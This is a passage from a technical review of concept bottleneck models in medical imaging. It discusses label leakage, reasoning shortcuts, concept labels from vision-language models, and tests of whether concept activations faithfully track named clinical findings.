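Because $V_{ED}$ is almost fixed, nearly all the variation in ejection fraction has to come from $V_{ES}$, which makes $V_{ES}$ effectively an estimate of the ejection fraction. That would explain why it still correlates with the true end-systolic volume (0.63), since a ventricle that pumps badly keeps more blood. Han and Kim argue that leakage cannot account for their result, because the two volumes determine the ejection fraction exactly and there is no extra information to leak. But the $V_{ES}$ activation probably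 does leak by Parisini and colleagues' definition, because it seems to reveal more about the target than the true volume does. The $V_{ED}$ activation is a better example of a wrong label without leakage, because it carries almost no information.

Han and Kim conclude that concept accuracy can conceal such a failure, but this depends on how one measures accuracy. An error in millilitres exposes it immediately. Correlation does not: for $V_{ES}$ it rose only from 0.63 to 0.66 when the volume labels cut the error from 43 to 16 mL. Han and Kim were caught out themselves by an earlier design, which penalised errors in the ratio $\rho = V_{ES}/V_{ED}$. Since $\rho$ is one minus the ejection fraction (as a fraction),

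$$|\hat\rho-\rho| = |(1-\widehat{EF})-(1-EF)| = |\widehat{EF}-EF|.$$

The penalty duplicated the existing loss. The normalised concept error stayed low throughout training, although nothing constrained the size of the volumes.

Adding the volume labels raised the error in ejection fraction by 0.4 points. This increase is small and uncertain, because the confidence intervals overlap and two runs at the same learning rate differed by 0.13. Giving the volume labels more weight did not further improve the volume predictions.

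The predicted volumes were also still compressed, with about half the true spread at either weight. Han and Kim suspect that resizing every video to the same grid removes the physical scale. In a separate set of recordings, one pixel covered anything from 0.011 to 0.061 cm. They have not shown that resizing causes the compression, and some compression is normal in any uncertain estimate. If an estimate has a correlation of 0.57 with the truth, as $V_{ED}$ does at $\mu = 3$, the best linear predictor under squared error has 0.57 times the true spread, or 26 mL. The observed spread of 22.5 mL is not far below that. The network may be unable to estimate volume well from these clips.

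The study is a July 2026 preprint that uses one dataset from one institution and two or three runs per setting. Its models are also mediocre. The best bottleneck has an error of 6.9 points, compared with 9.1 for a constant guess and 4.8 for an established video network. These limitations don't affect the algebra, which applies equally to other clinical ratios, such as heart width divided by chest width.

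### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Rescaling is one way a model can satisfy its training objective with concepts that have unintended meanings. When the concepts are yes-or-no, researchers call such solutions *reasoning shortcuts*, a term from work that combines neural networks with logical rules. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neurosymbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to concept bottlenecks. According to Han and Kim, the paper derives conditions under which training determines both the concepts and the label predictor.

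Suppose the chest X-ray model with the concepts "fluid on the left" and "fluid on the right" has a hard bottleneck and the target "fluid on one side only". Its label predictor is fixed to the correct rule, which is positive when the two concepts differ, and its encoder is trained on the target alone. If the encoder gets both concepts backwards, marking fluid as present when it is absent and vice versa, the model still predicts every target correctly, because reversing both values does not change whether they differ. Reversing a yes-or-no value does not change mutual information either, so both of Parisini and colleagues' leakage measures are zero.

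Many other encoders do equally well. There are four possible patients (no fluid, left, right, both), and for each one the encoder can output either of two combinations that give the correct target. That makes $2^4 = 16$ encoders with perfect accuracy, including the intended one. If the label predictor can also learn any rule, the number rises to 84, because the encoder only needs to never output the same combination for a one-sided and a non-one-sided case.

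Concept labels reduce these numbers, but how many labels a developer needs depends on the rule. With the fixed rule, labels for the left side would be enough, since the target then determines the right side. They would not be enough if the target were "fluid on either side", because the target would be positive whenever the left side has fluid, whatever the encoder outputs for the right.

According to Han and Kim, Bortolotti and colleagues count concepts as having their intended meaning even if the concepts have been swapped or each has been changed invertibly, so the backwards encoder would pass. This allowance is reasonable if somebody inspects the concepts after training and names them accordingly. But a clinician gets the names in advance, and would read "fluid on the left" when the left lung is clear. Han and Kim make the same objection for volumes, where an invertible rescaling makes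 the number useless.

This kind of error is unlikely in a model trained with a reader's label for every concept. It is more likely when the concept labels come from other images or from another model, as they usually do in post-hoc concept bottleneck models.

### Why random concepts work

A little linear algebra explains why post-hoc models can classify well from random concepts. Suppose that the frozen network's features depend on only two underlying quantities, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and that a random concept layer computes

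$$c_1 = 2z_1 + z_2, \qquad c_2 = z_1 - z_2.$$

Then $z_1 = (c_1+c_2)/3$ and $z_2 = (c_1-2c_2)/3$. A label predictor can therefore recover all the network's information from $c_1$ and $c_2$, whether the developer calls them "sclerosis" and "narrowing" or anything else.

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general case. Let the features be $a = Uz$, where $z$ has $m$ entries, and let a random matrix $P$ produce $K$ concept activations, $c = Pa$. If $K \ge m$, then with probability 1

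$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}c,$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which here undoes the multiplication by $PU$. If the original classifier computes its scores as $Wa$, a linear label predictor with weights $WU(PU)^{\dagger}$ reproduces them exactly. Networks often compute thousands of features that vary in far fewer independent ways, so a modest number of random concepts can be enough.

Real features fit this description only approximately. Even so, on photographs of 100 kinds of everyday objects, random concept layers did about as well as same-sized layers built from meaningful concept sources.

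### Labels learned from the wrong images or the wrong teacher

Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of shapes with known colours and textures, to test whether the concept labels were correct. They classified the objects from each concept layer's activations, using both a trained label predictor and the true rule that links concepts to objects. The true rule can't adapt to activations that mean something other than their labels, so it exposes false labels. Random guessing would be right one time in 36.

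| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on task images | Trained label predictor | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The abstract patterns show the effect of *dataset shift*. A layer that learned "striped" and the other concepts from such patterns was 98 per cent accurate on more patterns but 77 per cent accurate on the task images. For "striped", it learned a direction in the network's feature space that separates striped patterns from plain ones, and stripes on a single object do not necessarily move the features in that direction. The trained label predictor completely masked these errors because it had learned which wrong activations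 go with which object.

Schmalwasser and colleagues bound the damage with a result from the theory of domain adaptation. Leaving out a term for sample size and one that they treat as negligible, it is

$$\text{error on task images} \;\le\; \text{error on concept images} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d, \qquad \hat d \approx 2(1-2\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell the two sets of images apart. If it does no better than chance, $\hat d$ is zero. If it never errs, the bound adds 1 to the error, which rules nothing out, so $\hat d$ is more useful for ranking concept datasets than for guaranteeing anything. It correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of accuracy on Elements, and above 0.85 in a comparison of bird photographs with a general image collection.

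The main advantage of $\hat d$ is that a developer can compute it without concept labels for the task images. But the method assumes that a concept means the same thing in both datasets. If two hospitals apply "consolidation" by different criteria, $\hat d$ can be zero even though the label is wrong at one of them.

The last three rows of the table concern labels from vision-language models. CLIP and DINOv3 score how well an image matches a phrase, while Grounding DINO looks for objects that a phrase describes. Write $\tilde c_k$ for such a model's label for concept $k$, $c_k$ for the true one and $a_j$ for feature $j$ of the frozen network. For a linear concept layer, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that training on $\tilde c$ gives the same layer as training on the truth if, for every $k$ and $j$,

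$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c_k - c_k)\,a_j\big] = 0.$$

The labels may therefore contain errors, as long as the errors don't correlate with anything the network can see. The paper's example of an error that does correlate is a model that reports a boat whenever there is water. On chest X-rays, the equivalent would be a model that reports pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) whenever there is a drainage tube. The network has features for tubes, so training would make the "effusion" activation respond to them.

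Random errors do less harm, but Schmalwasser and colleagues are only partly right that they cancel out. If a developer flips a quarter of all labels at random, the best-fitting activation is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent. A cut-off at 0.5 still sorts the cases correctly, which fits the 98 per cent in the table, but 0.75 no longer means a 75 per cent chance that the concept is present. A soft bottleneck passes that distorted number to the label predictor.

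With labels from CLIP and DINOv3, concept accuracy was not much better than a coin toss. Grounding DINO's labels gave 85 per cent concept accuracy but almost no success under the true rule. The accuracy was high because Grounding DINO rarely detected the concepts, and "absent" is usually the right answer when each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture. In medicine, concept accuracy averaged over many rare findings could mislead in the same way.

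The researchers did not match the vision-language models' error rates to the random noise, so these figures do not fully separate the pattern of errors from the number of errors. Grounding DINO also scores best of the three on their measure of how closely errors follow the features, at 0.142 against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, although the true rule works worst on its labels. None of the benchmarks is clinical. They consist of synthetic shapes, birds and everyday objects, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failure partly to the gap between geometric shapes and the natural photographs it was trained on. X-rays also differ from natural photographs, but these experiments can't show how large the effect would be on X-rays.

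### CLEAR: 368,294 named observations

CLEAR, a chest X-ray model, avoids the mismatch with everyday photographs by learning from radiology reports. Han, Wu and colleagues (*CLEAR*, 2026) trained its image and text encoders on 873,342 pairs of X-rays and reports, so that an X-ray and its own report receive similar embeddings (lists of 768 numbers). This Han is not the Han of the ultrasound study.

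The developers' replies in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* explain where the concepts come from. A language model split the reports into 368,294 short observations, such as "mild cardiomegaly". The concept score $s_i$ for observation $i$ is the similarity between its embedding $t_i$ and the X-ray's embedding $e$. CLEAR also holds a second embedding of each observation, $u_i$, from a large language model. It adds these up in proportion to the scores, and a linear layer with weights $w$ converts the total into a score for the diagnosis. In outline,

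$$s_i = t_i^{\top}e, \qquad \text{diagnosis score} = w^{\top}\sum_i s_i u_i = \sum_i s_i\,(w^{\top}u_i).$$

The factor $w^{\top}u_i$ is the observation's "importance" for the diagnosis. It depends on the observation's wording and is the same for every X-ray.

Every score $s_i$ is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in $e$, so a linear layer on the image features alone could give the same diagnoses, as in Hu and colleagues' model. CLEAR's accuracy, such as its AUROC of 0.945 for pleural effusion, is therefore not evidence that any score measures the concept it is named after.

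The developers added two studies with three radiologists after reviewers questioned the concepts. In the first, the radiologists checked the text of 50 observations against the reports they came from, and rated 97.3 per cent faithful and none invented. In the second, they rated 130 pairs of a diagnosis and an observation that CLEAR ranked as important for it, and judged 89.8 per cent diagnostically relevant and none an artefact. They rated the names of the observations, not X-rays, so they would still have called "large left pleural effusion" relevant to effusion even if its score actually responded to a drainage tube. The second study therefore measured what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

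A third piece of evidence comes from enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the heart and the central part of the chest. The observations CLEAR ranked highest for it were mostly about atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), which often occurs in the same patients. When the developers kept only the 49,167 observations about the mediastinum and refitted the linear layer, the AUROC rose from 0.727 to 0.784. This improvement is useful in practice and suggests that the names carry some information about the scores. A comparison with 49,167 randomly chosen observations would make the evidence much stronger.

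The developers also report that only mediastinal observations drove the predictions afterwards, which was inevitable because they had removed all the others. But atelectasis may still influence the predictions. The 49,167 remaining scores all come from the same 768 numbers, and together they may still indicate whether the lung has collapsed.

One reviewer objected to the claim that every prediction was traceable to specific radiological observations. The developers withdrew the word "traceable". In Nature Biomedical Engineering's review file, they acknowledged that the scores reflect statistical similarity and that the model does not check whether the scores correspond to findings located in the image.

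The best evidence that labels track findings is in the supplementary tables of *CLEAR* (2026), which compare the model's scores for named findings with labelled X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data. For these tests, CLEAR had no training on diagnostic labels and compared a phrase such as "pneumonia" with "no pneumonia". The AUROC was 0.937 for pneumonia in a Vietnamese dataset and 0.966 for pleural effusion in a Spanish one, but 0.514, close to guessing, for air trapping in the same Spanish dataset. For nodules, it was 0.665 in the Spanish dataset and 0.586 in one from Indiana. Some labels therefore track their findings well and others hardly at all, and the tests cover several dozen findings out of hundreds of thousands of observations.

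Some of the observations describe things CLEAR cannot detect. Its developers also built an ordinary concept bottleneck from selected observations, and the supplement lists 47 of them as additional concepts. More than half of these describe a change over time, such as "Bilateral pleural effusion has worsened" and "Left apical pneumothorax resolved". CLEAR scores one X-ray at a time, and a single X-ray cannot show whether an effusion has grown since last week. The activation must reflect something else, perhaps severe disease, which radiologists may more often describe as worsening.

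## Which tests show whether a concept label is faithful?

A test of a concept bottleneck can examine the encoder, the label predictor or both together, and a good result for one implies little about the other.

### Concept accuracy

Concept accuracy tests only the encoder. It detects obvious cases where a score doesn't track the concept it is named after. For example, if a programming error swaps the names of the inner and outer osteophyte scores, both scores will match the radiologists' labels poorly.

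Concept accuracy is less reliable for rare findings. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wang, Hou and Chen, 2024) reports a concept accuracy of 91.35 per cent on Skincon, a collection of 3,230 skin photographs, using only concepts that appear in at least 50 of them. For a concept that appears in exactly 50, an activation that always indicated "absent" would be 98.5 per cent accurate but have an AUC of only 50 per cent. AUC is therefore the safer measure, and on Skincon it was 82.14 per cent.

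The result also depends on the test cases. An "effusion" activation that responds to drainage tubes can match the labels well on ordinary films. Measuring accuracy on films with a tube but no effusion, or an effusion but no tube, would reveal the error.

Concept accuracy also misses leakage, as in the mammogram example. Parisini and colleagues demonstrate this with pairs of models that have nearly the same concept accuracy and the same task accuracy. For each model they replaced every activation with the true concept value and measured the accuracy of the label predictor, $A_{\text{true}}$. They compared it with $A_{\text{ref}}$, the accuracy of a similar label predictor trained on the true values from the start. The difference is the *intervention score*,

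$$S_{int} = A_{\text{ref}} - A_{\text{true}},$$

and lower is better. All three datasets are synthetic. TabularToy consists of numbers, and the other two consist of computer-generated images of simple shapes.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logit, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
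| dSprites | Logit, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

Both 3dshapes models predict essentially every concept and target correctly. Since $A_{\text{ref}}$ is 1 on this dataset, the second model's accuracy drops from 100 to about 33 per cent when the true concept values replace its activations. Those activations were already on the correct side of 0.5, so the replacement changed only their exact values.

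### Intervention curves

An *intervention curve* plots task accuracy as a tester replaces activations with true values, one concept after another. If the label predictor relies on the named findings, correcting errors should raise accuracy. If it relies on extra information in the activations, each replacement removes some of that information, and accuracy may fall.

Parisini and colleagues write that a poor curve has perfect specificity as a sign of leakage, meaning that it occurs only when there is leakage. This claim is too strong, because a concept can be wrong without leaking. The chest X-ray model that reverses both "fluid on the left" and "fluid on the right", and predicts positive when the two values differ, classifies every patient correctly, and neither activation leaks. If a radiologist corrects only the left side, the model becomes wrong about every patient. Correcting the right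 side as well restores its accuracy to 100 per cent.

The ultrasound model that lost its units would behave similarly. If it estimates volumes of 1.8 mL for the full ventricle and 0.81 mL for the contracted one, when the true volumes are 100 and 45 mL, the ejection fraction is still correct at 55 per cent. Correcting the full volume to 100 mL changes the ejection fraction to 99 per cent, and then correcting the contracted volume to 45 mL brings it back to 55 per cent.

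In both examples, the error appears in the middle of the curve and disappears at the end. The intervention score uses only the end, where no encoder activations remain, so it measures only the label predictor. A hard model scores zero by construction, even if its encoder's outputs are random.

Results on real skin lesions follow the same pattern. *Measuring What Matters* tests corrections on Derm7pt, a set of magnified skin photographs for which clinicians annotated seven concepts, and simulates the corrections from those annotations. With a bottleneck trained on the clinicians' labels, accuracy rose from 69.0 to 83.8 per cent once every concept was open to correction. With labels from CLIP, it started at 69.7 per cent, fell to 60.0 with up to two corrections per lesion, and returned to 68.8 once all seven concepts were open to correction. Comparing only the first and last of these figures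 would show a loss of 0.9 points and miss the drop of almost 10.

The drop is good evidence that the CLIP-based labels are unfaithful, but it does not show what went wrong. The activation for "irregular streaks" might carry extra information, it might measure something other than streaks, or the inserted values might have been poorly chosen. These activations are similarity scores with no natural value for "present" or "absent", so the researchers inserted the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

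A rising curve does not rule out leakage either, because it shows the net result of two effects. If correcting the encoder's mistakes adds 12 points of accuracy and erasing leaked information removes 5, the curve rises by 7 points despite the leakage. Parisini and colleagues add that the curve does not measure leakage at all in concept embedding models, where models that leak more may respond better to interventions.

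### Giving the model its own answers

To separate the two effects, the tester can enter the model's own prediction, rounded to "present" or "absent", instead of the true value. For example, if the model estimated a 91 per cent chance of a spiculated margin, the tester enters "present". This doesn't change any finding, so accuracy should stay about the same unless the label predictor was using other information in the activation.

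*Measuring What Matters* applies this test to pictures of fictional robots, which the models sort into two types by body parts such as feet and knees. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on robots that received an intervention. The models in the first four rows learned from correct labels for the concepts that determine the type. The last row shows a bottleneck whose concept labels came from CLIP.

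| Model | Own answers entered | True values entered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Concept embedding model | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| ProbCBM (concepts as probability distributions) | −15.3 | +3.2 |
| ECBM (energy-based model) | −11.2 | −1.6 |
| Bottleneck with CLIP labels | −11.3 | −14.7 |

The concept embedding model does well on the intervention curve, gaining 18.0 points when given the true values, but it loses 16.4 points when given its own answers. For the bottleneck with CLIP labels, the researchers attribute the loss to leakage, because the model's own answers reduced performance nearly as much as the true values did.

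Part of any such loss may have a legitimate cause, however. An activation of 0.6 can express uncertainty about whether a finding is present, and rounding it to 1 removes that uncertainty. The researchers chose the concepts whose correction was most likely to change the prediction, and these are often the uncertain ones. A fairer test would also measure the loss for concepts with activations near 0 or 1, where rounding removes little legitimate information.

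### Leakage scores

Intervention tests show the damage but not which activation causes it. Parisini and colleagues therefore turn their two definitions of leakage into scores. The *concepts-task leakage score* (CTL) for concept $i$ is

$$CTL_i = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(\hat c_i;\,y) - I(c_i;\,y)\}}{H(y)},$$

where $H(y)$ is the entropy of the target, or the uncertainty about the diagnosis before anyone looks at the concepts.

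Suppose that half the lesions in a dataset are melanomas, so that $H(y)$ is 1 bit. "Irregular streaks" agrees with the diagnosis in 80 per cent of lesions, with errors equally common in both directions, and the true concept therefore carries 0.28 bits about it. The activation carries 0.53 bits, as much as a sign that agrees with the diagnosis in 90 per cent of lesions. The score is

$$CTL_i = \frac{0.53 - 0.28}{1} = 0.25.$$

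The activation removes a quarter more of the uncertainty about melanoma than streaks themselves could.

The *interconcept leakage score* (ICL) does the same for a pair of concepts. Write $R(a,b) = I(a;b)/\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$ for the information that two quantities share, scaled by their entropies. Then

$$ICL_{ij} = \max\{0,\; R(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - R(c_i, c_j)\}.$$

Papers usually report the average over all concepts or pairs, which can hide a serious fault. If one concept out of 18 has a CTL of 0.25 and the others have zero, the average is 0.014. Scores for individual concepts are more useful to a clinician, and Parisini and colleagues suggest using them to judge the risk of intervening on each concept.

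Both scores compare amounts of information without measuring what the information is about. If the "streaks" activation recorded a different sign instead of streaks, and that sign also agreed with melanoma in 80 per cent of lesions, its CTL would be zero. An activation of pure noise would also score zero, because the formula replaces negative differences with zero.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* proposes a different quantity, the information that the activations add about the target when all the true concepts are already known:

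$$I(y;\,\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c,\, c).$$

To estimate conditional leakage, a developer trains one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the activations, then compares how well they predict the target. This detects the substitute for streaks if that sign is not on the concept list. But conditional leakage is always zero when the true concepts fully determine the target. In the OR experiment, an activation for $c_1$ that had become a copy of the target would have a CTL of $0.50/0.81 \approx 0.62$ and a conditional leakage of zero. Conditional leakage detects only information from outside the concept list, while CTL also detects when an activation carries information about other concepts on the list.

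The conditional measure has had less testing, all of it on synthetic data. In simulations with known amounts of leakage, the estimates usually moved in the right direction, but they depended on the type of classifier, and some were negative, which the true quantity cannot be.

### Do the scores predict what happens under intervention?

Parisini and colleagues trained many soft and logit models and correlated their leakage scores with their intervention scores. For comparison, they included an older measure, the *Oracle Impurity Score* (OIS). To compute it, a developer trains a small network for every ordered pair of concepts to predict the true value of one concept from the activation of the other. The skin-lesion dataset HAM10K has 18 concepts, so it requires 306 networks. The score summarises how far these networks' AUCs differ from the AUCs obtained when the true concept values are used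 as inputs instead.

| Correlation with intervention score | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data (range over six settings) | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.82 |
| Bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10K) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The skin lesion result is the only clinical one, and it is the weakest for all three scores. CTL's correlation of 0.49 with intervention score means it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in that score between models ($0.49^2 \approx 0.24$). That is enough to help a developer choose between designs, but not enough to show that an individual model's concept labels are faithful. The correlation for ICL narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.054$).

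Parisini and colleagues say both their scores systematically outperform the OIS. Their figures support this for CTL, which has the higher correlation in all eight settings. ICL does better than the OIS in five and slightly worse in the other three.

The OIS has three further problems. It does not use the target, so it cannot measure concepts-task leakage. For hard models, it is well above zero and similar to its values for soft models that leak heavily, whereas CTL and ICL stay close to zero. One likely reason is that the formula squares the differences between AUCs, so the score rises with leakage but also when an activation reveals *less* about another concept than the true value does. The OIS also varies considerably when recomputed for the same model, because the networks start from random values.

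This validation is partly circular because it compares CTL with the intervention score, and Parisini and colleagues themselves regard intervention performance as insensitive. A high correlation shows that CTL detects the leakage that interventions already reveal, but it is weaker evidence that CTL detects the leakage that interventions miss. The matched pairs have the same limitation, since the researchers used interventions to decide which model in each pair leaked more.

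Leakage scores also measure information that is available in an activation, whether or not the label predictor uses it. In *Measuring What Matters*, a plain bottleneck had measurable leakage on a concept list that omits some foot shapes, yet replacing its activations with its own yes-or-no answers left its accuracy unchanged. Its label predictor had learned from true yes-or-no values and apparently did not use the extra information.

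The concept embedding model gives a more extreme example. About 40 per cent of the test robots had a type of foot that was absent from training. A simple classifier trained on the model's concept vectors for these robots could tell pointed feet from flat ones with about 99 per cent accuracy or better. But the model's own accuracy was 7 to 20 points lower on these robots than on robots with familiar feet, depending on the run. The vectors contained information about foot shape in a form that the label predictor had not learned to use.

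### When the model does not need its concepts

The opposite error is more dangerous, because a model can have concept activations with little leakage and not use them to predict the class label. In *Measuring What Matters*, the energy-based model ECBM had the lowest leakage scores of the four designs compared, close to zero, because it predicts the class label from the image until someone intervenes on the concepts.

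The researchers confirmed this by retraining ECBM without the concept terms in its loss. It no longer learned any concepts, but its accuracy before interventions rose by about 8 points on average over four runs. ECBM therefore did not need the named body parts to make its predictions, and learning an incomplete list of them had made those predictions worse. The first interventions also reduced accuracy, because ECBM then switches to predicting from its concept values. With CLIP labels, correcting at most one concept per robot lowered accuracy from 83.8 to 66.2 per cent.

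An easier way to detect a bypass is to set the concept activations to zero and check whether the output changes. Knee-xRAI's combined path kept most of its agreement with the recorded grades when this was done.

The reverse result is much weaker evidence, although Wang and colleagues rely on it. Their model predicts named concepts for skin lesions, breast ultrasound and lung nodules, and adds a few unnamed concepts to improve the diagnosis. To test faithfulness, they reset every concept score above a chosen threshold to zero and reran the label predictor. With a low threshold, the diagnostic AUC fell to 50 per cent. They conclude that the test shows the model's explanations are faithful.

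Setting every concept score to zero shows that the model uses the scores, but not that their labels are faithful. With every score at zero, the label predictor receives the same input for every patient and cannot do better than chance. The same would happen if the concepts had shuffled names or were random projections like those that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested. The test therefore provides no evidence that the score labelled "irregular streaks" is related to streaks.

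The meaning of the result also depends on whether Wang and colleagues zeroed the unnamed concepts. If they did, the fall to 50 per cent was inevitable. If they zeroed only the named ones, the fall would show that the unnamed concepts contributed nothing by themselves, which is a stronger finding.

Another problem is that, for the yes-or-no concepts in the skin and breast datasets, resetting a score to zero does not show how the diagnosis would change if the finding were absent. By the paper's equations, the label predictor receives each score before the logistic function converts it to a probability, so a score of zero means a 50 per cent chance that the finding is present. The reset therefore replaces a confident "present" with "unsure".

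### Reading the concept from the right place

Testing whether an activation responds to the named finding requires changing the image. *ConceptSMILE* alters photographs of the retina and records the responses for three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye). It tests MedSAM, a network that outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. Neither system is a concept bottleneck model that predicts a diagnosis from its concepts, so the results concern only whether the responses track the named concepts.

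The researchers used 40 photographs, ten from each of four public datasets, and divided each into about seven regions. They blacked out 50 different combinations of regions in each photograph and measured how much each concept response changed. They fitted a second model to these changes to estimate how strongly each region influences each concept. They then checked whether the influential regions were the ones containing the named structure.

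For MedSAM's vessel concept, the regions matched fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.91 depending on the dataset and the weighting method. For its lesion concept, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.41, where 0.5 is chance, so regions with lesions usually ranked below regions without them. The researchers attribute the variable lesion results to lesions being small and scattered. The coarse division of the image probably contributes too, because a small haemorrhage fills little of a region that covers a seventh of the photograph.

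A separate measure is the correlation between how much relevant tissue was blacked out and how much the concept response changed. The vision-language model did best on vessels, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.71 that were statistically significant in all four datasets. MedSAM's vessel correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.50, and none was significant under the same weighting.

Even the good result, a correlation between the response and the loss of vessels, may have another explanation. Vessels run through most of the retina, so blacking out more vessels usually means blacking out more of the photograph, and the response may fall only because the picture gets darker. A control that removes the vessels but leaves the surrounding retina visible would distinguish between these explanations.

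*ConceptSMILE* also tests *stability* by adding a date or a hospital logo to the photograph and measuring how much the new explanation overlaps with the original, where 1 means no change. With a logo, the overlap for MedSAM's vessel concept was 0.25 to 0.43, although a logo has no bearing on the vessels. A similar test could expose the sclerosis activation that detects a clinic's marker, by pasting the marker onto films of healthy knees and checking whether the activation rises.

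A stable concept can still be wrong, because an activation that barely responds to anything will also be stable. When the researchers added a date, the vision-language model's lesion explanations had an overlap of 0.98 to 1.00. But its lesion response correlated only weakly with the blacking out of lesions (0.18 to 0.45), and none of these correlations was significant.

Localisation tests cannot distinguish between findings that occupy the same place, however fine the regions. Streaks, dots and an atypical pigment network can all lie within a few millimetres of skin, so an activation named "irregular streaks" would pass a location test even if it responded to the pigment network. Wang and colleagues' heatmaps for individual concepts in two example images have the same limit. They can make an explanation more plausible, but they do not show which features of a highlighted lesion the model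 used.

### Which test detects which failure?

The table lists the tests that can expose each failure. "Partial corrections" means the middle of an intervention curve, where only some of the model's activations have been replaced.

| Failure | Tests that can detect it | Tests that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder never recognises a rare finding | AUC for that concept | Average concept accuracy; leakage scores |
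| Concept names are swapped or values reversed | Concept accuracy; partial corrections | Zeroing; leakage scores; intervention score |
| A measurement has lost its unit | Error in the original unit; partial corrections | Correlation with the true value; intervention score |
| An activation carries extra information about the diagnosis | CTL; the model's own answers; a falling intervention curve | Concept accuracy; zeroing |
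| An activation carries information about another listed finding | ICL; OIS | Concept accuracy; zeroing; conditional leakage |
| The diagnosis bypasses the concepts | Zeroing; retraining without concept labels | Concept accuracy; leakage scores |
| The encoder reads a finding from a marker or device | Adding or masking the marker; accuracy on films with only one of the two | Accuracy on ordinary test films; zeroing |
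| The encoder reads a finding from a different one in the same place | Accuracy on cases with only one of the two findings | Localisation; stability; zeroing |

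## Can concept labels be made more faithful, and at what cost?

The crudest remedy for leakage is to pass only "present" or "absent" through the bottleneck. In the mammogram example, the encoder's 0.99 for the cancer and 0.91 for the scar both become 1, so the label predictor can no longer distinguish the two women. If half of masses with spiculated margins are cancers, it gives each woman a 50 per cent chance of cancer, which is all that the margin alone can justify.

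### Yes-or-no values and independent training

Rounding concept predictions to yes or no is not enough to make them faithful if the label predictor learns from the encoder's output. In the digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues, the concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the images contained neither digit. With perfect yes-or-no answers, every image would get "no" twice, and the label predictor could only guess between odd and even. If the encoder mistook some 9s, and no other digits, for 4s, a sequentially trained predictor would learn that "is a 4" means an odd number. An independently trained predictor learns from the true concept labels, where nothing is a 4, so it cannot learn to exploit the mistake.

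Parisini and colleagues use "hard" for models that are also trained independently, and state that such models cannot leak by definition. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* states that hard concepts still leak, but less. Much of this disagreement is about terminology. The experiments in *Measuring Leakage* all use soft values, so its claim about hard concepts rests on earlier work by Mahinpei and colleagues. Their evidence was the 78 per cent accuracy they obtained from yes-or-no answers about 100 random planes.

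However, those answers were true, and both papers' leakage measures exclude any information that the true concepts reveal. An encoder that always gives the true answers therefore scores zero on both, so the 78 per cent is not evidence of leakage by either measure.

An encoder's yes-or-no errors can favour the right diagnosis even if it never sees a diagnosis in training, so "by definition" is also too strong. Suppose again that irregular streaks agree with melanoma in 80 per cent of lesions. Streaks are hard to see in these photographs, so the encoder learns to report them whenever it sees a plainer sign that agrees with melanoma in 90 per cent. The concepts-task leakage score is again 0.25, but now in a hard, independently trained model. The model diagnoses 90 per cent of lesions correctly, and a dermatologist who corrected every streak label would lower that to 80 per cent. Parisini and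 colleagues restrict their experiments to encoders that are capable of learning their concepts, and in those the scores of hard models stay close to zero. Developers can rely on that result only if they can show that their own encoder is capable of learning its concepts.

How much accuracy a model loses by being faithful depends mostly on the concept list. On the knee X-rays, where ten concepts cover most of what radiologists grade by, independent training raised the error in the predicted grade only from 0.42 to 0.44. For skin lesions, predicting from the true values of ten of the 18 features gives only 84 per cent accuracy, so a faithful model using those ten cannot do much better. Espinosa Zarlenga gave an independently trained model 22 of the 112 usual concepts for bird photographs, and it identified the species only 47.6 per cent of the time.

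### Penalising what the label does not explain

Other remedies keep the continuous activation and change the training objective. An early attempt, concept whitening, makes the activations uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues found that they could still predict any of three concepts about digits from any of the whitened representations. This is possible because uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. For example, if one number ranges evenly from −1 to 1 and another is its square, their correlation is zero although the first determines the second.

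*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that the usual loss requires an activation to contain its concept but never requires it to contain nothing else. The paper's *minimal concept bottleneck model* adds the missing requirement. During training, the encoder computes an activation $\hat c_j$ for each concept and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which gives $z_j$. Training then maximises

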